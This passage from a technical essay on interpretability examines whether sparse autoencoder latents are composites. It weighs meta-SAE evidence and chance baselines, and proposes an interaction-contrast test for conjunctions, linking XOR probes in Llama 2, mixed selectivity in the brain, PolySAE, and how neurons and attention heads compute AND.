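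Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A latent for Albert Einstein had meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

*Showing SAE latents are not atomic using meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), an earlier post by members of the same team, lists strengths of 0.19 to 0.31 for the Einstein meta-latents. If the six directions were perpendicular unit vectors, they would explain only about 37% of the Einstein decoder vector, but the true share depends on how much they overlap. The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition is incomplete, writing that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents".

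Unlike a "blue square" latent, which fires whenever its two parts occur together, the Einstein latent fires on references to Einstein, not on every famous German scientist. According to the post, its decoder vector decomposes because Einstein always has these attributes, so the sparsest solution is for one latent to add them all. Californian cities are presumably part of the Android latent for a similar reason. A decomposable decoder vector shows which other directions a latent writes, but it doesn't show that the latent detects their conjunction.

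Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asking it to pick that latent's description from a list of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers described random latents, so recognising the general topic would often be enough. For example, "science" alone would usually separate Einstein from four unrelated descriptions. The meta-latent descriptions were also not fully independent of the answers, because GPT-4o-mini had written each one from the latents that used that meta-latent, which could include the latent being tested. With 2,304 meta-latents and about four active per decoder vector, each meta-latent is used by about 85 latents on average, so this overlap probably had a limited effect.

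A high interpretability score for an automated description also doesn't show that the description corresponds to something the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights often get scores similar to those for trained transformers.

The match with smaller autoencoders is better evidence that the meta-latents reflect the activations. Many meta-latents closely matched a latent in a 3,072-latent autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from the smaller autoencoders and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse.

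But similar sets of parts can still give different decompositions. In the 2024 post, the researchers linked two latents if they shared a meta-latent, then made a second set of links between latents that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent autoencoder. Only about 29% of the links were the same, so the parts a composite latent appears to have depend considerably on the method.

The post also used the meta-latents to edit facts about cities. Replacing GPT-2's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent made the model favour France, French, Europe and the euro all at once. Removing three meta-latents from the Tokyo latent and adding one from Paris changed the language and currency but left Tokyo in Japan and Asia. This suggests that some of the recovered directions affect the output separately. However, the researchers found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities'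 meta-latents, and one edit that moved Tokyo to France added a meta-latent for the letters "-us". They called the obvious explanation for that result unsatisfactory.

### How much would fit by chance

A commenter on the 2024 post doubted that decomposability showed a fault in the dictionary, arguing that a meta-SAE might compress even an ideal dictionary if it could discard some rare properties with little loss. One of the researchers replied that the latents of an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but was unsure whether such a dictionary was possible or desirable. Judging the 55% figure requires knowing how well a meta-SAE performs on vectors with no parts in common.

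A rough calculation gives a lower limit for random vectors. For a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space, the best of 2,304 random candidate parts has a cosine similarity of about 0.12 and explains about 1.5% of the direction's squared length. The best four together explain about 5%. A trained meta-SAE would do better because it can adapt to accidental patterns in its data, but it has only one meta-latent for every 21 decoder vectors. The figure for purely random vectors would almost certainly be far below 55%.

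Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and decoder vectors probably lean towards those directions whatever they represent, which makes them easier to fit than purely random vectors. If decoder vectors were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random candidates would explain about 30%.

The Einstein latent shows how large this background overlap can be. Its closest matches in the 3,072-latent autoencoder include a latent for astronomical terms, with a similarity of 0.30, and a latent for Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations, with a similarity of 0.29, even though the latter has no obvious connection to Einstein. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never be that similar.

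In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of baseline matters. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B's activations with the decoder vectors fixed at random values. With about 160 latents active, decoder vectors drawn evenly from all directions explained 43% of the variance, and random vectors that matched the covariance of the activations (how much they vary in each direction) explained 57%. An ordinary trained autoencoder explained 85%. These figures measure variance explained in activations and involve far more active latents, so they can't be subtracted from the 55%, but the same design would work on decoder vectors.

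The study also shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee correct parts. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained several kinds of autoencoder on them. One kind, BatchTopK, limits the average number of active latents across a batch and was also used for the GPT-2 meta-SAE. When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 directions, while a stricter TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them. So the meta-SAE's 55% figure alone doesn't rule out that most of its parts are wrong. However, the meta-SAE had a much smaller dictionary relative to its input, so it may behave differently, and the match with smaller autoencoders is evidence in its favour.

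Published work on meta-SAEs offers only partial baselines. Bussmann and colleagues tried a meta-SAE with random meta-latent directions but don't state the share it explained. Their comparison tests whether the learned directions fit real decoder vectors better than random ones do, but it doesn't measure how well a trained meta-SAE would fit decoder vectors with no shared parts.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Matryoshka autoencoders with ordinary BatchTopK ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries together, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages them to keep general latents. In the largest dictionaries tested, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka decoder vectors and 55% of the variance of the BatchTopK ones. The difference suggests that the training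 method affects how many parts decoder vectors share, but it doesn't show how much of the 42% a meta-SAE would explain by chance.

A suitable baseline would be a meta-SAE of the same size and sparsity, trained on random vectors that match the decoder vectors in number and covariance. Testing each meta-SAE on decoder vectors withheld from training would show how much of the fit was memorisation. None of these studies reports such a comparison, so it is unknown how much of the 55% reflects shared concepts.

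Knockoffs are a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. The method creates a decoy for each candidate variable, with the same correlations but no connection of its own to the outcome, and keeps only variables that clearly outperform their decoys. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied it to 512 latents from the small language model Pythia-70M. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, the method selected 129 latents that helped predict whether film reviews were positive.

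That experiment tested latent activations against labels, using 4,096 sentences as separate observations. Decomposing one GPT-2 decoder vector would instead use its 768 coordinates as observations, and these are not independent draws from a population. There would also be 2,304 candidate parts, but Enkhbayar's method needs more observations than candidates. Decoy parts could still provide a useful informal check, but the guarantee about false discoveries would not hold.

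### Training against decomposable decoder vectors

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent decomposable decoder vectors during training instead of analysing them afterwards. The method trains an autoencoder and a meta-SAE together and penalises the autoencoder when the meta-SAE can reconstruct its decoder vectors. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder vector $d_i$, the penalty for that latent is

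$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The penalty $p_i$ equals 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder vector $i$ perfectly and approaches 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by the constant $\sigma^2$. The autoencoder's loss includes the average of $p_i$ over all latents, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda_2$. Training alternates between ten steps for the autoencoder and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting to the new decoder vectors.

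The main experiment used GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. Levinson tried nine combinations of $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$ and compared the resulting autoencoders with one trained without the penalty. The best setting, $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, reduced the average co-occurrence of latents by 7.5%. Levinson measured co-occurrence by the absolute value of the phi coefficient, a correlation between two on-off variables that is zero when they are independent.

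Interpretability scores were 7.6% higher with the penalty, rising from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To produce the scores, a language model read a description of each latent and had to tell a real example of the latent firing from an altered one. The gain was uneven across latents. When Levinson matched the latents of the two autoencoders, the one trained with the penalty scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs.

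The penalty also raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. Substituting the reconstructed activations into the language model raised its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary autoencoder.

With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the method failed. Co-occurrence rose by 2.6% to 3.8% instead of falling, and squared error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes the failure to a strong penalty forcing directions apart even when their overlap reflects real structure in the data. The same failure appeared in Gemma 2 9B. At the setting that worked best for GPT-2 large, Gemma's interpretability scores rose by 8.6%, but effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed, and the autoencoders had not finished training.

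The 7.5% figure may overstate the penalty's effect. The autoencoder used for comparison had an average co-occurrence of $2.27 \times 10^{-3}$, so a 7.5% reduction gives about $2.10 \times 10^{-3}$ with the penalty. Four other autoencoders trained without the penalty averaged about $2.15 \times 10^{-3}$. If these figures are comparable, the reduction relative to those four is only about 2%, though that would still be larger than the variation among them.

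Lower co-occurrence is also an ambiguous sign of success. If blue and square occur independently, separate latents for them have zero correlation, and splitting a composite dictionary reduces co-occurrence. But if they usually occur together, their separate latents will usually fire together, so splitting the composite raises co-occurrence. An autoencoder gains most from merging the parts in this second case. Levinson recognises that splitting a latent can raise or lower average co-occurrence, but argues that in a large dictionary the many small correlations between blended directions will dominate.

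Levinson's examples are mostly words with several senses. Without the penalty, one Gemma latent fired on "cookies" in both recipes and discussions of web browsers. With the penalty, the autoencoder had one latent for the food and two for the browser data. Such splits are improvements if the aim is a latent with one coherent meaning, but they don't show a conjunction separating into its parts, since "cookies" in the context of baking is arguably more of a conjunction than "cookies" in general.

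The formula doesn't single out artifacts. It exerts a force on each decoder vector proportional to the reconstruction error $d_i - \hat{d}_i$ multiplied by $p_i$. If the meta-SAE reconstructs $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ exactly, the penalty is at its maximum but the force is zero. If the meta-SAE can reconstruct only the $u$ and $v$ parts of $(u + v + w)/\sqrt{3}$, the squared error is 1/3. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the force is then close to the largest possible, and it pushes the decoder vector further towards $w$. Real reconstructions are never exact, so there will be some force on most composite latents, but it can make a decoder vector harder to reconstruct while leaving its parts combined.

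Levinson remarks that a decomposable latent, such as the one for Einstein, may still be a good use of a dictionary element. A model might well need a signal specific to Einstein to recall facts about him, even if much of the decoder vector consists of "scientist" and "German".

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) took a simpler approach and penalised high cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors. This can miss composites with many parts. A decoder vector made of four equal, perpendicular parts has a similarity of only 0.5 with each, yet the four together reproduce it exactly. The same limitation applies to the average similarity between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour, which the Matryoshka study, *Tree SAE* (2026) and *C²R* (2026) use to measure composition. That average can also be high for reasons unrelated to conjunctions, such as near-duplicate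 latents.

### Interpreting the remainder

When the parts don't fully explain a decoder vector, the first thing to check is the limit on how many parts the fit can use. A latent with six real parts will always have a remainder if the fit can use only four. Raising the limit may remove the remainder, but it also makes a chance fit more likely, so a random baseline needs the same limit.

Some of the remainder may be noise, because decoder vectors are estimates that depend on the training data and the random starting values. Retraining the autoencoder with different starting values and repeating the fit would help to identify the noise, which should point in a different direction each time. Anything present in the activations should tend to reappear.

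A stable remainder may still be a third concept, as in the last row of the table. Bussmann and colleagues say Einstein's remainder may represent something unique about him or may itself be decomposable. If blue squares in the data are usually large, the remainder may represent size, and the researcher can look for the same direction in large red circles. An interaction component would appear when blue and square occur together but not when either occurs alone. A third concept found only on blue squares, such as a particular company's logo, would follow the same pattern, so the comparison needs inputs that vary colour and shape while keeping everything else the same.

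## Testing whether the activations hold more than the sum of the parts

With four inputs that differ only in colour and shape, a researcher can look for an interaction component without an autoencoder and without knowing the directions for "blue" and "square". Let $x_{11}$ be the activation with both parts, $x_{10}$ the activation with blue alone, $x_{01}$ with square alone and $x_{00}$ with neither. The interaction contrast is

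$$\Delta = x_{11} - x_{10} - x_{01} + x_{00} .$$

If $m$ stands for everything the four inputs have in common, such as the rest of a sentence, the two test networks with a conjunction signal give

$$\Delta = (m + u + v + w) - (m + u) - (m + v) + m = w .$$

Adding $x_{00}$ makes the shared part $m$ cancel. In the separate-parts and later-conjunction networks, the same sum comes to zero.

This contrast avoids two weaknesses of decomposing the decoder vector. First, it detects a conjunction signal along $u + v$. If a blue square gives $1.2(u + v)$ instead of $u + v$, the contrast is $0.2(u + v)$. Second, a correlated third concept such as size cancels as long as the four inputs are equally large.

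A non-zero contrast shows that the layer holds a non-additive signal, but it is not evidence that the model uses that signal. If the contrast is zero, later layers may still combine the parts.

Real activations vary for many other reasons, so a researcher would average the contrast over many sets of four inputs. Noise would still give this average a nonzero length even if the true contrast were zero. To correct for this, the researcher can split the sets in half, average the contrast in each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. On average, this product equals the squared length of the true contrast, which is zero if the contrasts are only noise.

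### Why XOR is a better test than AND

The contrast is closely related to XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two parts is present. A linear probe gives each activation a score $s(x) = r \cdot x + t$ and answers yes if the score is positive. To read XOR, it needs positive scores for $x_{10}$ and $x_{01}$ and negative scores for $x_{11}$ and $x_{00}$. Therefore

$$s(x_{11}) - s(x_{10}) - s(x_{01}) + s(x_{00}) < 0 .$$

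The constant $t$ cancels, leaving $r \cdot \Delta$ on the left. This cannot be negative if $\Delta$ is zero, so a linear probe can read XOR only if $\Delta$ is non-zero.

AND has no such requirement. A probe that adds the blue and square signals can read it in all four test networks.

| Network | Contrast | Linear probe for AND | Linear probe for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-parts | $0$ | works | fails |
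| Later-conjunction | $0$ | works | fails |
| Unused-conjunction | $w$ | works | works |
| Used-conjunction | $w$ | works | works |

In the last two networks, the score $u \cdot x + v \cdot x - 2\,w \cdot x$ equals 1 when exactly one part is present and 0 otherwise.

When the contrast is zero, a probe for XOR can still get three of the four cases right, for example by answering yes whenever blue or square is present. If the four cases are equally common, a probe can therefore reach 75% accuracy on an additive layer, and only accuracy above that is evidence of an interaction component.

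### Contrasts with other causes

Transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer, and this normalisation can create a contrast by itself. Suppose the network only adds its parts, and the shared part $m$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$ and $v$. After rescaling, the blue component has length 0.71 when blue occurs alone but 0.58 on a blue square, because the square component takes up some of the fixed length.

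Even XOR becomes readable by a probe. With weight 1 on $m$ and 0.366 on each of $u$ and $v$, the probe's score is 1.00 when neither or both parts are present and 0.97 when exactly one is. Such a small gap would be hard to use in a noisy network. The effect also shrinks quickly as the shared part grows. If $m$ is ten times as long as each part, adding the square shortens the blue component by only about 0.5%. Measuring the residual stream before normalisation helps, but earlier layers also received normalised inputs and may have written the effect into the stream.

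A network may also write less of each part when both are present, so that a blue square gives $0.8(u + v)$. This saturation produces a contrast of $-0.2(u + v)$, but a linear probe still cannot read XOR, because the segment from $x_{00}$ to $x_{11}$ crosses the segment from $x_{10}$ to $x_{01}$. Measuring how much of the contrast lies outside the span of $m$, $u$ and $v$ is useful because rescaling and saturation along these directions cannot explain that portion. The portion inside the span is ambiguous, since it could come from these effects or from a real conjunction signal.

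Imperfect matching is harder to fix. To study a latent for Michael Jordan, one might compare "Michael Jordan" with "Michael Smith", "Peter Jordan" and "Peter Smith". The contrast would include all the model's associations with the player, such as basketball and Chicago. Averaging over many other names removes effects specific to Smith and Peter, but not those specific to Michael Jordan. Combinations can also differ from their parts in how common they are or how many tokens they take up.

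### Unexpected XORs in Llama 2

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) discusses a puzzle raised by Marks, who reported in January 2024 that language models often make XORs linearly readable for no evident purpose. Marks had set out to refute this idea, which seemed to require a great deal of capacity, since $N$ concepts have roughly $2^N$ XORs, counting those of three or more concepts.

The main experiment used Llama-2-13B and statements that a city is, or is not, in a certain country. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks trained linear probes on the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. The probes could detect whether the statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. They could also detect the XORs of these properties with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. One of these XORs, whether a statement begins with "Alice" or contains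 "not" but not both, has no obvious value for predicting text.

Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the statements without "not". A probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not". The result also held when the name came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

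Accuracy can be high even when the interaction component is small. Marks ranked perpendicular directions by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" appeared along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

A weak XOR signal would also help explain why probes often transfer to new kinds of input. Suppose a probe for blue is trained only on inputs without squares. On those inputs, "blue" and "blue XOR square" always agree, so the probe will use both directions. On squares they always disagree. If the XOR signal is $k$ times as strong as the blue signal and the probe weights each direction by its strength, the margin between its two answers falls from $1 + k^2$ to $1 - k^2$, counting the blue signal's contribution as 1. With equal strengths, the margin is zero and the probe does no better than chance. With $k = 0.3$,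 the margin falls only from 1.09 to 0.91. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on negated ones.

A commenter on Marks's findings attempted a replication and got a weaker result, using a different model and product reviews labelled by sentiment, again with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the name and the sentiment were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and never exceeded 75%. A layer that only adds the two features together could have produced that accuracy. The commenter called the result preliminary, but it suggests that probes can't always read XORs from a model's activations.

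### Random networks as a control

If random weights produce the same contrast, the contrast can't be evidence that the network learned a conjunction. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of Llama's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two stayed at the 75% that additive signals allow. Random processing in a large network was therefore not enough to explain the original result.

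Some other accuracies in the shuffled network were below 50%, probably because of how the data were split. If half of all statements about India are true and the training set happens to contain more true ones than false, the test set must contain more false ones than true. A probe that learns "India means true" will then do worse than chance on the test set. Keeping matched statements in the same set avoids this.

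Another commenter passed random vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s through ten random ReLU layers. XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Transformers often represent information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

As a related control, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained autoencoders on randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. The interpretability scores resembled those from trained models, most closely in the larger models. In another version, each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

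However, latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in randomised models remained tied to one or a few. If a composite latent also appears in a randomised copy, training did not produce the conjunction. Its absence is less informative, because the copy may lack one of the parts. For example, probes on the shuffled Llama could no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, so that model could not serve as a control for XORs that involve truth.

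### Accidental and useful interactions

Under several explanations, the XORs are by-products. One is that attention heads have a limited amount of attention to distribute, so a head that copies information about both "Alice" and "not" may copy less about each when both are present. Neurons that respond to both can also saturate. The model then represents each part slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference if it is consistent. Marks favoured another possibility, that many useful features each correlate slightly with a combination of the two parts and the probe adds up these weak signals.

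Newgas's explanation comes from a small network trained to compute many ANDs at once. Its neurons responded to any pair of inputs in four patterns, and a weighted sum of these patterns can produce any yes-or-no function of the pair. Random first-layer weights gave similar results. But the weights needed to read XOR were about 2.4 times as large overall as those for a single input. Since training usually penalises large weights, a probe that could use either would normally rely on the single input, which would explain why probes still generalise.

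A signal that a probe can read this way may still be of little use to the network, because the probe's accuracy measures only whether a linear threshold can separate the feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that are merely separable from features that a weighted sum can recover with small error on every input. Neurons can reliably combine features that are recoverable in this sense, but not always those that are only separable.

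In the other group of explanations, the XORs are useful or might become useful. Early layers could compute many combinations because any of them might be needed in later layers. If so, models trained to be sparse should have fewer unused XORs. "Not" is also a special case, since its purpose is to reverse the meaning of something else.

Later results on truth and negation support this last point. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes the direction from false to true separately for statements with and without "not", then subtracts one from the other. Apart from its sign, this difference is the interaction contrast for truth and negation. It separates statements by whether the claim would be true without the "not", which a model needs to compute before it can determine whether the full statement is true.

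The order of computation fits this account. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the interaction direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, while the general truth direction explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the interaction direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2, one each for the truth of the statement, the truth of the claim without "not", and the presence of "not".

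These three properties also show that an interaction depends on the choice of parts. Each property is the XOR of the other two, or the opposite of that XOR. The truth of the bare claim appears as the interaction if a researcher takes truth and negation as the parts, while truth appears as the interaction if the parts are the bare claim and negation. A non-zero contrast therefore means that the activations are not additive in the chosen parts, but it does not show that the network started from those parts and combined them.

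### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists apply the same test to single neurons. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues (2013) with the term "mixed selectivity" for prefrontal neurons that encode combinations of variables. The mixing is nonlinear if a neuron's response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the individual features. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* equates nonlinear mixing with an interaction effect in an analysis of variance. In a two-by-two design, a neuron's interaction effect is one coordinate of the interaction contrast.

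Nonlinear mixing lets a linear readout make more distinctions. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* recounts that Rigotti and colleagues found such mixing raised the dimensionality of population activity in monkeys performing a memory task. In the blue-square example, the activations of an additive network form a flat parallelogram, and a linear probe can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of the two parts. The signal $w$ lifts one corner out of the plane, so the probe can also compute the other two, XOR and its opposite.

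Flatness also has an advantage, which is that it helps readouts generalise. If the contrast is zero, adding blue changes the activation the same way whether or not the object is square, so a readout for blue learned on circles will work on squares. Bernardi and colleagues (2020) studied this geometry of abstraction, and an earlier abstract of the work, in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), reports representations that allow such generalisation in the monkey prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus. A small interaction component can provide some of both benefits, as it seems to in Llama 2.

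Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, say that brain areas where mixed selectivity has been observed almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two areas it examined.

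An interaction can appear in nearly every neuron without being learned. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir, a network with fixed random internal connections in which only the readout learns. Of its 1,000 neurons, 99.9% showed a significant interaction between two task variables. Significant interactions in single units are therefore very weak evidence that a network learned a conjunction. Comparing the size of the contrast with the contrasts for unrelated pairs of concepts would be more informative.

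An interaction can also be useful for something other than the conjunction. Johnston and colleagues show that conjunctive codes can protect information against noise, so a later layer might use $w$ to detect blue and square each more reliably, without treating blue squares differently.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tracked neural activity while animals learned a task in which an XOR predicted the outcome. At first the activity encoded all the available variables, which resembles the idea that a network's early layers compute many combinations. It then became lower-dimensional, and an XOR readout trained under some conditions worked increasingly well under others. The same comparison is possible in a language model. If the contrast for two concepts points in the same direction across many contexts, the model is more likely to have a dedicated signal for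 their conjunction than if the direction varies.

### Reducible features

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) take a different approach to finding structure that does not split into parts. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into two statistically independent components, or if it is a mixture of components that are not active together. They measure independence by rotating the feature to find the angle at which its two components share the least information, and they detect mixtures by looking for a direction along which as many activations as possible are close to zero.

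"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests groups of latents with similar decoder vectors for irreducibility. Its best-known findings are circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on which the days of the week or the months appear in order. These features are irreducible but are not conjunctions of two concepts, so irreducibility does not imply a conjunction.

Unlike the interaction contrast, the independence test depends on whether the parts tend to occur together in the data. If blue and square occur independently, the activation $a\,u + b\,v$ splits into two independent components, and adding $ab\,w$ prevents this split. But if blue objects are often square, even the separate-parts network fails the test, although it only adds its parts. An autoencoder also gains most from merging correlated parts, so the test is least reliable in the cases where it would be most useful.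 The mixture test does not help much when parts are either on or off, because any part that is usually absent looks like a mixture.

### Autoencoders with product terms

The interaction contrast requires the researcher to choose the parts in advance. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead built an autoencoder that learns interactions for many pairs at once. Its encoder is the usual one, but its decoder adds products of latent activations:

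$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_{i \le j} z_i z_j\, e_{ij} + \text{terms for triples} .$$

The decoder adds the vector $e_{ij}$ when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. With one latent for blue and one for square, this autoencoder could reconstruct the activations of all four test networks. The pair vector would be $w$ in the two networks that have a conjunction signal and zero in the other two. Learning a free vector for each of the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents would be impractical, so for GPT-2 small, all the pair vectors are combinations of the same 64 directions.

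In the main example, from a passage about beer and espresso, PolySAE represented the word "Starbucks" with a latent for "star", a latent for coffee and tea, and their interaction. The ordinary autoencoder used a latent for companies such as Apple and Google. Koromilas and colleagues argue that an additive decoder cannot distinguish this composition from the co-occurrence of "star" and "coffee". But the product $z_i z_j$ is non-zero whenever both latents are active, so if both fired on "star" in a review of a five-star coffee shop, PolySAE's decoder would add the same pair vector.

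Across pairs of latents, the strength of the learned interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active together. For the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's latents, the correlation with joint activity was 0.82. Koromilas and colleagues conclude that the product terms capture compositional structure instead of surface statistics.

However, the comparison is uneven. Covariance measures how latents vary together on the data, so it is almost bound to correlate strongly with co-occurrence. The interaction strengths come from the decoder's weights alone, and arbitrary weights would also have a correlation near zero. The correlation of 0.06 therefore shows that the weights don't just reflect co-occurrence, but not that they represent anything the network composed. Training PolySAE on a randomised transformer would provide a better baseline. It would also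 help to check whether $e_{ij}$ lies mostly in the plane of $d_i$ and $d_j$, since a product term can fit saturation as easily as a new concept.

Reconstruction error provides little evidence that ordinary autoencoders miss much non-additive structure. PolySAE's error was higher than an ordinary autoencoder's in seven of twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. The activations may still be non-additive, because an ordinary autoencoder can use composite latents to reconstruct interactions. PolySAE's individual latents predicted labels such as topic and language about 8% better on average. This suggests product terms change how the dictionary divides up concepts, but it doesn't show what the network computed.

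GPT-4o-mini also rated how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched the combined meaning of their two latents, and 12% scored above 0.9. Interpreting that figure would require the same ratings for pairs that often occur together but interact weakly.

Claflin (2026, *Feature Integration Spaces*) roughly estimates how much products of latents add. Claflin trained an autoencoder on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error from its latents. This reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from weighted sums of latents and only 4.5% from products. The products' share could be larger with a more flexible model of the interactions.

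Claflin also used a two-by-two design, crossing formal and casual language with emotional and neutral language. Changing one learned interaction feature affected the model's word predictions non-additively (p = 0.027). Claflin had picked this feature from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the four conditions, so a single p-value of this size is weak evidence.

Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 with pairs of latents. Adding the decoder vectors for "Canada" and "oil" to layer 8, for example, led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline. In 324 tests covering 27 concepts, steering raised the target word in the model's ranking 71% of the time. But the researchers added only $d_i + d_j$, the sum of the parts, without the pair vector $e_{ij}$. The later layers could apparently compute the combined concept from the parts alone, as in the later-conjunction network, where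 the contrast is zero.

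## Finding the components that compute the conjunction

Copying and adding signals can't create a non-zero interaction contrast, so an earlier neuron or attention head must have combined the parts nonlinearly. If a researcher finds that neuron or head, and switching it off removes the interaction but leaves the parts, then the network computed the conjunction.

### How neurons and attention heads make an AND

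When a ReLU neuron receives the blue signal $a$ and the square signal $b$, each with a weight of 1, its behaviour depends on its bias.

| Bias | Neither | Blue | Square | Blue square | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no bias, the neuron only adds its inputs. With a bias of −1, it computes an exact AND, firing only when blue and square are both present. With a bias of −2, it never fires. Neurons with biases between 0 and −2 contribute some interaction, even if they also respond to blue or square alone.

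A neuron can also help compute the conjunction without firing on blue squares. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ fires only on blue objects that are not square, and its contrast is −1. Subtracting its output from the blue signal $a$ gives $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, which equals 1 for a blue square and 0 otherwise. A researcher who lists only the neurons that fire on blue squares would miss this neuron.

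Many current language models, including the Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. If one sum is $a$ and the other is $b$, the neuron outputs about 0.73 for a blue square and 0 for everything else, without a bias term.

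In text, the parts often start at different positions. In the phrase "blue square", the activation at the second word begins with only the square signal, so an attention head first has to copy the blue signal there. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the previous word and copies its colour. The activation at "square" becomes $0.8\,u + v$, and the neuron with a bias of −1 outputs 0.8. In "red square" the neuron's input is $1 - 1 = 0$, and in "blue circle" it is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, so the neuron outputs zero in both cases.

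A head can also create an interaction without any neurons, because its attention depends on the words at both positions. If it puts 80% of its attention on "blue" when the current word is "square", but only 20% when the current word is "circle", it writes $0.8\,u$ in one case and $0.2\,u$ in the other. If it writes nothing when the colour is "red", the contrast is $0.6\,u$, even though the head only copies colour.

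### Tracing the interaction to its source

Before normalisation, the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and everything that earlier heads and neurons have added. The contrast of a sum is the sum of the contrasts, so

$$\Delta = \sum_c \Delta_c ,$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the contrast in what component $c$ writes for the same four inputs. The embedding drops out if the current token depends on only one of the parts. For a neuron, $\Delta_c$ is its contrast, as in the last column of the table, multiplied by the fixed vector that the neuron writes. The share of the interaction that comes from component $c$ is $\Delta_c \cdot \Delta / \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, and the shares of all components add up to 1.

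A component with a large share may only be passing the conjunction on, as when an attention head copies $w$ from an earlier position. The researcher can check by also calculating the contrast of the component's input. If the input is additive and the output is not, the component created the interaction. Otherwise, the researcher continues the search in earlier layers.

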